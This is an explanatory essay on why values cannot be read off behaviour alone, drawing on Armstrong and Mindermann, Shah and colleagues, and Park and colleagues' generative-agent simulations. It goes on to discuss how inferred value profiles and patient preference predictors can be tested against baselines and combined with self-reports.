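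The intended pair probably needs more, because it has to specify which of Joan's acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about what is rational, so the account includes choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

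This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. If Joan's brain does contain something like a planner and a set of values, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain them too, and the intended pair could be about as short as the reflex.

The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, since it is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original. A strict preference for simplicity could still count against it. If every extra bit halves a theory's probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But differences this small depend on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed pair would be shorter.

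The choice between two theories of a person's values matters even when both predict the same behaviour, because an assistant would lock Joan's feed on one theory and leave it open on another. A physicist could also reverse two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out, but this doesn't undermine physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that the physicist can use either version, since both give the same predictions.

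### What more data settles

Suppose a system starts out thinking that the first pair in the table is three times as likely as the second. Each night it applies Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(what Joan did | first pair) / P(what Joan did | second pair)

Both pairs give the same probability to everything Joan might do, so the fraction is always 1 and the odds are still 3 to 1 after ten thousand nights. Over the same period the system may get much better at predicting her, for example by learning that she reads for longer before elections and leaves her phone alone on holiday. More data reduces ordinary prediction error but not the uncertainty about which pair is right. Armstrong and Mindermann separate the two problems by assuming that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

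*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for records of someone's past. Joan's records could be identical in two possible worlds, even though she would want the feed locked in the first and open in the second. A system that has only the records must lock the feed equally often in both worlds. If it locks the feed 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time in the first world and 30% in the second, and no rule can be right more than 50% of the time in both.

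The proof still allows for an experiment that tells the two Joans apart. Taking the feed away for a week would do so if they would react differently. But Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs also predict the same reaction to every experiment, so the results would only be more behaviour that fits all the pairs equally well.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a related conclusion by a different argument. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked how to derive a reasonable account of what the person wants. He called this the "easy" version of the problem and thought it was still far from solved. Researchers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of Joan would only imitate her, including her late nights. To help her do better than she does on her own,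 a system needs a model of her mistakes, and improving accuracy doesn't identify which parts of her behaviour to discard.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out getting this model from behaviour alone, and Christiano worries that nobody knows how to write it by other means either. Even if everyone agreed to dismiss reflexes and reversed planners, somebody would still have to decide which of Joan's late nights were lapses. Christiano thinks simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving somewhere, but probably not for running a company or designing a city. He also suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question of what a person really wants was not well defined.

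### Deciding in advance what counts as a mistake

The most direct response is to add the missing judgement by hand, as Armstrong and Mindermann recommend. They call such additions normative assumptions. One example is "people mostly do what they value", which rules out the reversed planner. Rawat and Rust also conclude that nobody can recover unique rewards and beliefs from behaviour without strong prior assumptions, and they find relatively little work on people who reason imperfectly.

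*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that methods which assume perfect choices can't tolerate any departure from that assumption, whereas the noisy formula tolerates many kinds. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that the noisy formula gives wrong results when people make the same mistake repeatedly, as Joan may be doing with her late nights.

A more detailed assumption about human biases can also do more damage if it is wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, but a system that assumed she overvalued immediate pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

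Behaviour can be evidence against a particular assumption about how people make errors, because a model that uses it may predict badly. But a model that predicts well could still be wrong about people's values, because other combinations of values and errors would predict just as well. Adding assumptions therefore helps to identify values only if there is independent reason to believe those assumptions.

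### How people read one another

People infer each other's values all the time, and often agree. Most of Joan's friends would guess that she doesn't want to be awake at one in the morning, and she might confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and not as a counterexample to the theorem, although it looks like one. Evolution may have given people similar instincts for reading both one another and themselves, which would explain why Joan agrees with her friends.

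On this view, an AI system could borrow the same instincts from people. Developers already do this, sometimes without noticing. Suppose a company trains a program to detect clickbait, using headlines that its staff have labelled. The staff mark the articles they think people will click on but wouldn't really want to read. The program learns the staff's judgement about readers' mistakes, and if most readers share that judgement, it will probably serve them well.

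However, these instincts work best on familiar kinds of people in familiar situations. They give less guidance about what someone would want if she could edit her own memories, or if AI systems had transformed her society. The instincts also vary between people, even in ordinary life. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Two companies with staff from different countries could therefore build different ideas of error into their products, and each might see its own choices as routine debugging.

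Successful prediction doesn't show that the instincts are right, either. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts two reasons for treating someone as having goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was interested in predicting what the person will do, and a bad prediction exposes a bad guess about their goals. An assistant is trying to find out which goals it should satisfy, and it may misread Joan's goals but still predict her behaviour correctly every night.

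### Learning mistakes where the goal is known

If researchers know what someone is trying to do, they can work out what mistakes she makes, then allow for the same mistakes when they don't know her goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that takes the first step. The researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, which let them infer what the players believed about where to serve. The researchers attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

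Shah and colleagues tested the whole procedure on simulated agents moving around small grids in which some squares gave rewards. Of the twelve kinds of agent, some were short-sighted or overconfident, for example, and half also chose their moves partly at random. In one version, a neural network learned how each kind of agent planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. They measured what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed.

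| How the method treated the planner | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% | 59% |
| Assumed noisy choices | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learned it from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learned it together with the goals, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learned it together with the goals, with no such start | 2.6% | 69% |

The result in the last row nearly demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point experimentally. The method that predicted moves best revealed almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted, so a developer who chose by predictive accuracy would have picked the worst method for that purpose.

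Learning from known goals did much better, but the experiment made it easier than it would be with people. Each simulated agent planned the same way on every grid, whereas people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The way Joan misjudges the time it takes to catch a train may reveal little about why she reads at midnight. The neural network also did much worse than an exact planner when the agent chose perfectly, earning 86.9% of the possible reward after training on known goals, compared with 98.1% for the exact model.

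The method also needs somebody to supply the known goals. This is fairly safe in tennis, though a player might be saving energy or hiding an injury. In most of Joan's life, the researchers would have to rely on their own ability to judge what other people want.

### Inferring unseen values from known ones

Another gap in the evidence, described by De Font-Reaulx (2025) in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is that people care about many things they have never had a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin almost certainly values other things, such as health.

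His proposal is that people value most things for their effects on other things, so that a system can infer values from values as well as from actions. He gives a formula for this. When an outcome o affects others that either happen or don't, it comes to

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] · [V(x) − V(not x)]

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Each term in the sum is how much she believes o changes the chance of another outcome x, multiplied by how much she cares about x. Suppose Miriam would give up 100 units of value to avoid flu, and believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine is then worth 20 units to her, even if she has never had one. If she believes she is already immune, it is worth nothing to her.

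De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have overlooked this because a utility function can record that Miriam values the vaccine but not that she values it because of the flu. Profiles would be more useful if they included these reasons. If Joan values being alert at work and believes sleep helps, a system could predict that she would object to a 6 a.m. alarm test in her building, even though her records contain nothing like it.

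However, the method needs some values to start from, and it can't correct them if they are wrong. If every value in the formula changes sign, so does every value it produces. The reversed Miriam wants the flu, dislikes the vaccine, and has a planner that makes her get vaccinated anyway. Her values fit together just as well as the real Miriam's. De Font-Reaulx treats the ambiguity of behaviour as a separate problem, which he thinks prior information about a person's values and beliefs can partly solve.

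The method also depends on the person's beliefs, which can be false. He leaves open whether an assistant should help someone smoke who values smoking only because they think it is harmless. The inference is easiest when nearly all of a person's values agree, as they do about scorpions. When someone's desire to follow the news conflicts with their desire to sleep, the system also needs to know how much each matters to them.

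### Speech is behaviour too

Asking Joan what she wants does not avoid this problem, because her answer is also behaviour and so belongs to π along with her scrolling. If she says, "I wish I had gone to sleep," the reversed pair can explain that too. On that reading, she wanted to stay awake, and her planner makes her say the opposite of what she wants. More interviews would only add behaviour that both pairs predict.

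Joan's answer becomes evidence about her values once the system assumes a link between the two. *Normative assumptions* gives "stated regret is accurate" as an example, and discusses extending it to other things people say. Assuming that stated regret is accurate rules out the reversed pair, because that pair implies Joan's regret is inaccurate.

Most people would accept that others generally mean what they say, and there is little reason to doubt someone who says "I wish I had slept". But the assumption is too strong if it covers everything a person says. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people asked to judge what is rational sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. A system that treated every statement as true would have to accept conflicting answers.

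A developer might make the narrower, more easily defended assumption that Joan's regret about last night is more trustworthy than her explanation of why she stayed up, since people can give fluent reasons for views they never expressed. Joan could also say which of her acts she regards as lapses, and the system could use this to interpret the rest of her log.

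## Testing an inferred value profile

Even if a developer has decided which of Joan's statements and actions to trust, the profile built from them may still be wrong about her. Nobody can look up her true values, so researchers compare the profile with things they can observe, usually in one of four ways.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the profile with her questionnaire scores | The system can reproduce how she describes herself | Whether she describes herself accurately |
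| Predict answers the system hasn't seen | The profile extends beyond the evidence used to build it | Whether it describes her or just people like her |
| Predict later choices with something at stake | The profile holds up when acting on a value costs something | Whether she endorses those choices |
| Ask her to review the profile | She recognises herself in it | Whether she would have accepted a different profile too |

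Comparing the profile with a questionnaire is easy, but a system that sees through Joan's exaggerations will score worse than one that copies them.

Predicting later choices is a more demanding test, but failures are hard to interpret, since Joan may have been tired or short of money. Accurate predictions can also be misleading. In the experiment with simulated agents, the method that best predicted the agents' moves learned almost nothing about their goals.

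The last test is the only one in which Joan says what she endorses. But people defer to fluent explanations, as some users of the chat-based profiles did. A developer could show Joan her own profile, a stranger's and the average person's, without labels or explanations. If she is as happy with the average profile as with her own, her approval is weak evidence that her own profile captures her values.

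### The average person

A profile with nothing personal in it can do well on these tests because people's values resemble one another. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, studied how people in 63 nations rated ten values. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, benevolence came first on average and power last. Each sample's average ratings correlated with those of the other twelve at 0.92 on average. Samples of teachers and students from more than 50 nations gave similar results.

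These correlations describe whole samples, in which individual differences mostly cancel out. One person will usually match the international average less closely than her country does, but the match can still be close enough to mislead. In the table below, the first column of numbers gives the averages from the 13 nations, and the numbers in the other columns are made up.

| Value | Average person | Joan | Profile A | Profile B |
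|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-direction | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Security | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Hedonism | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Power | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| **Correlation with Joan** | 0.91 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Someone who had never heard of Joan could submit the average person's scores as her profile and get a correlation of 0.91. Profile A is wrong about everything that distinguishes her. For example, she cares more than most people about self-direction, but Profile A shows her caring less. Its correlation is still 0.72, mainly because it ranks power last.

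To see what a system has learned about Joan in particular, a developer can subtract the average person's score for each value.

| Value | Joan | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Self-direction | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Security | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Hedonism | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Power | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Correlation with Joan** | 1 | −0.97 | 0.98 |

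Profile A now correlates with Joan at −0.97, while Profile B still correlates at 0.98. The average person's scores all become zero, so their correlation with anything is undefined. Correlations over only five values can easily be this extreme, so a real test would pool many people. Subtracting other people's average for each value also differs from centring a questionnaire, which subtracts Joan's own average across all the values.

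Researchers can get a similar result by correlating predicted and actual scores across people for each value separately. A system that gives everyone the same score on a value then gets no credit for it.

The result depends on which group's average the developer subtracts. In Schwartz and Bardi's data, students worldwide put hedonism seventh of the ten values, but American students put it third. A system that predicts that an American student cares about pleasure could appear to have inferred her individual values, even if it used only her nationality and student status. With a stricter baseline, the developer predicts each person's values from demographic details such as age, education and nationality, and credits the profile only with any improvement on those predictions.

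### Allowing for inconsistent answers

People don't answer a questionnaire identically twice, so even an excellent simulation of Joan would not match all her answers. Researchers often allow for this by dividing the simulation's accuracy by her own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of her answers the simulation matches / share she repeats on a retest

Suppose Joan repeats 80 of 100 answers two weeks later, and a simulation matches 64 of her original ones. Its normalised accuracy is 64/80, or 0.80. If it also matches 64 of her neighbour's original answers, but he repeats 95 of his, its normalised accuracy for him is only 64/95, or 0.67.

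This measure still gives credit for knowing what most people think. If the most common answer to each question matches 60 of Joan's, a program that knows nothing about her gets 60/80, or 0.75. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance from that baseline to her own consistency the simulation covers:

(64 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 20%

Like the retest reliability of a personality test, a person's own consistency is a benchmark that a simulation can exceed. If Joan gives her usual answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time, her answers on two occasions will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A simulation that always gave her usual answer would agree with her 90% of the time, so it would score 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

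### Simulating a thousand people

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked about their life stories and views on current issues. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

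The simulations matched 68.9% of people's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' backgrounds and attitudes. People repeated 81.3% of their answers two weeks later, so the normalised accuracy was 0.85. Simulations that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cautions that the 0.85 score covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, and doesn't show whether a simulation would stay faithful to someone over time.

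Park and colleagues later revised their study of the same people, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The revision adds a simpler baseline, the most common answer to each question. The last two columns below are derived from the first.

| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered from baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
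| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own retest | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

The model clearly learned something about individuals from the interviews, though 0.87 overstates how much. The 2024 study also found interviews more useful than survey answers, but the newer model did equally well with either.

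Much of what the model learned may not concern values. The General Social Survey also includes questions about people's circumstances, and Park and colleagues give the example of a model inferring that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Interviews helped most with topics such as work and religion, while survey answers helped most with attitudes.

Simulated personality scores can correlate highly with people's actual scores even when the simulations capture little about each individual. Simulations based on demographic details correlated at 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if they had given everyone the average scores.

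The participants also played five games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with someone else. These games are the closest the study comes to testing real choices. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the prediction used | Average error |
|---|---|
| The average choice in each game | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 0.27 |
| The interview | 0.28 |
| The interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
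| The person's own retest | 0.21 |

Knowing more about people didn't make the predictions better. A smaller model that the researchers trained on other answers from the study reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The simulations also tended to choose the highest-earning option more often than people did. Five artificial games can't show how well a profile would predict everyday choices, but the results are a reason not to assume that accuracy on surveys carries over to behaviour.

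### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a model that imitates one particular person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans, each based on the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

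Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the answer scale and subtracting the result from 1. They calculated correlations across people separately for each outcome, so predicting the average answer for every twin did not raise the correlation.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
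| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins given the 500 answers were no more accurate than those given demographic details, although the correlation was higher. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of two people from similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, but the twins put the two people in the right order. The twins would therefore be more useful for finding out which person felt less in control, but no more useful for estimating either person's rating.

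The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their answers correlated less with people's own answers when one answer was more socially acceptable than another. This is a bad sign for value profiles, since most people think it looks good to care about others.

Versions using newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't beat the best version of the original. But Park and colleagues' revised results suggest the problem isn't permanent. Their simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched the person's answers 73% of the time and those of a model with no personal information 64% of the time. Simulations based only on demographic details matched the person 61% of the time and the model 75% of the time.

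The two teams' results are probably compatible. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to an established survey that covers some of the same topics as their interviews, while Peng and colleagues used many new questions that had little to do with the information the twins were given. Peng and colleagues' 19 studies didn't test the revised method, so it could still do poorly on such questions. For now, a developer shouldn't expect a profile based on Joan's views about news and sleep to predict what she thinks of an unfamiliar dilemma.

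### Patients who cannot correct the profile

Joan can object if her profile is wrong, but a patient in a coma can't. When doctors need to know whether such a patient would want them to keep her alive, they usually ask a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) covers 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their representatives, mostly relatives, predicted their answers. The predictions were right about 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, found a median agreement of 71%, with studies ranging from 33% to 100%.

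Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives' predictions with those of a rule that ignores the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than most, which may be why the relatives did better than 68%.

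*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, shows that a high percentage of correct predictions can be misleading. Representatives were asked whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and they were right in 192 of 200 cases (96%). But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

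Many people object to using a rule like this even if it is as accurate as a relative, because it ignores the patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes training a language model on material from the patient, such as her emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. The model would predict which treatment she would choose, how strongly she would feel about it, and how much say she would want her family to have. In the paper's hypothetical example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women her age might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing could suggest that she would accept it.

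Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that such a model is unnecessary if the patient's writing reveals her wishes, because her family could read the relevant passages. If her writing doesn't reveal them, the model will fill the gap with what people in general tend to want, in words that sound like hers. Her family may not be able to tell which of these the model has done. Training also strips out the context of a remark, such as whether she was joking. Marchegiani would rather have AI find the patient's own statements and show them word for word, with their date, context and source.

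This is a strong objection to showing a family only a prediction, but it doesn't cover an intermediate case. A patient may never have mentioned tube feeding, yet have written dozens of messages about independence, her faith and her grandmother's last illness. No single passage settles the question, but together they may suggest an answer. Park and colleagues found that their interviews contained an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A system could infer an answer and list the passages it used, so that relatives could disagree.

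The problem of checking predictions is harder to avoid. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that a patient may die without anyone learning what she wanted, and that if she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. They recommend testing predictions on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. But these answers may not last, since about 30% of patients change their end-of-life care preferences in unpredictable ways, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

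In early tests, models have predicted people's preferences about as accurately as relatives do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped. It compared three models. One used only demographic details, another added information likely to be in medical records, and the third added more about the person's preferences. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three did better than the participants' partners. None was trained on a person's own writing, so the study doesn't test the central part of Earp and colleagues' proposal.

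Language models have done about as well. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments after seeing a sample of answers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, notes that the 70% came from data in which preferences were homogeneous. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise a patient who wants something unusual.

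All these tests used surveys or hypothetical choices. *Patient preference predictors revisited* reports that no hospital or clinic had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. Relatives may also want to limit a predictor's role. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea but generally wanted to decide for themselves how to use the prediction. The other five said they had chosen what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

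A better use may be to make the prediction while the patient can still correct it. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that the model draft an advance directive (a document stating which treatments someone would want) for the patient to edit and approve. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), Sim, Quek and colleagues had 15 people train an AI agent to represent them in such decisions. They conclude that designers need to manage users' expectations and decide who oversees the agent and when it should stop acting. In Singapore, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project is building an assistant that learns a patient's priorities by working through scenarios with her.

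### Combining statements and traces

A system that has both Joan's statements and her phone's log can ask her about any conflict between them. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time about whether she puts sleep above news, and their errors are independent. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so they agree in 58% of cases. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). In the other 42% of cases, each source is equally likely to be right, so asking her is most useful then.

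Averaging the survey and the log would hide the disagreement between them. If the survey puts the importance of sleep to Joan at 6 and the log suggests 2, the average of 4 makes her look lukewarm about sleep, when she may care about it a great deal and have trouble putting the phone down. Agreement between the sources can also mislead if their errors aren't independent. Someone who likes to seem well informed may say in surveys that she is, and also share serious articles she hasn't read.

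Besides separating observations from inferences, as Ding and colleagues suggest for messages, a profile could keep Joan's own statements apart from her phone's records:

- **Said, 3 March, in a survey:** sleep matters a great deal to her.
- **Recorded, 4–13 March:** the news feed was open past midnight on nine of ten nights.
- **Inferred, low confidence:** she values being informed, or she finds it hard to stop reading.
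- **To ask:** what was happening on those nights, and is she content with how late she stayed up?

The system asks its question before offering any explanation, so that Joan doesn't simply accept one. She might say that she fell asleep with the feed open, which would correct the record. She might say that there was an election, which would explain the nights without changing how much she values sleep. Or she might say that she no longer cares much about sleep. The system should then keep the March statement with its date instead of overwriting it, in case she changes her mind again.

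Marchegiani's proposal for patients would help here too. If each inference links to Joan's exact words or to the relevant part of the log, she can see whether the system took a joke seriously. She should be able to delete an inference as well as rate it. Her corrections are also self-reports, and she may prefer a flattering profile to an accurate one, so a developer should still test the corrected version against choices she makes later.

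No published experiment seems to show that statements and traces together reveal someone's values better than either does alone. The nearest result is Park and colleagues' gain of about three percentage points from combining interviews with survey answers, but both are self-reports. A direct test would build profiles of the same people from statements, from traces and from both, then compare each with a demographic baseline. It would use the profiles to predict later choices and have people review them without knowing how each was made. It would also need a version with extra statements in place of the traces, because any additional information might improve a profile, and a few more questions would be less intrusive than a month of phone records.
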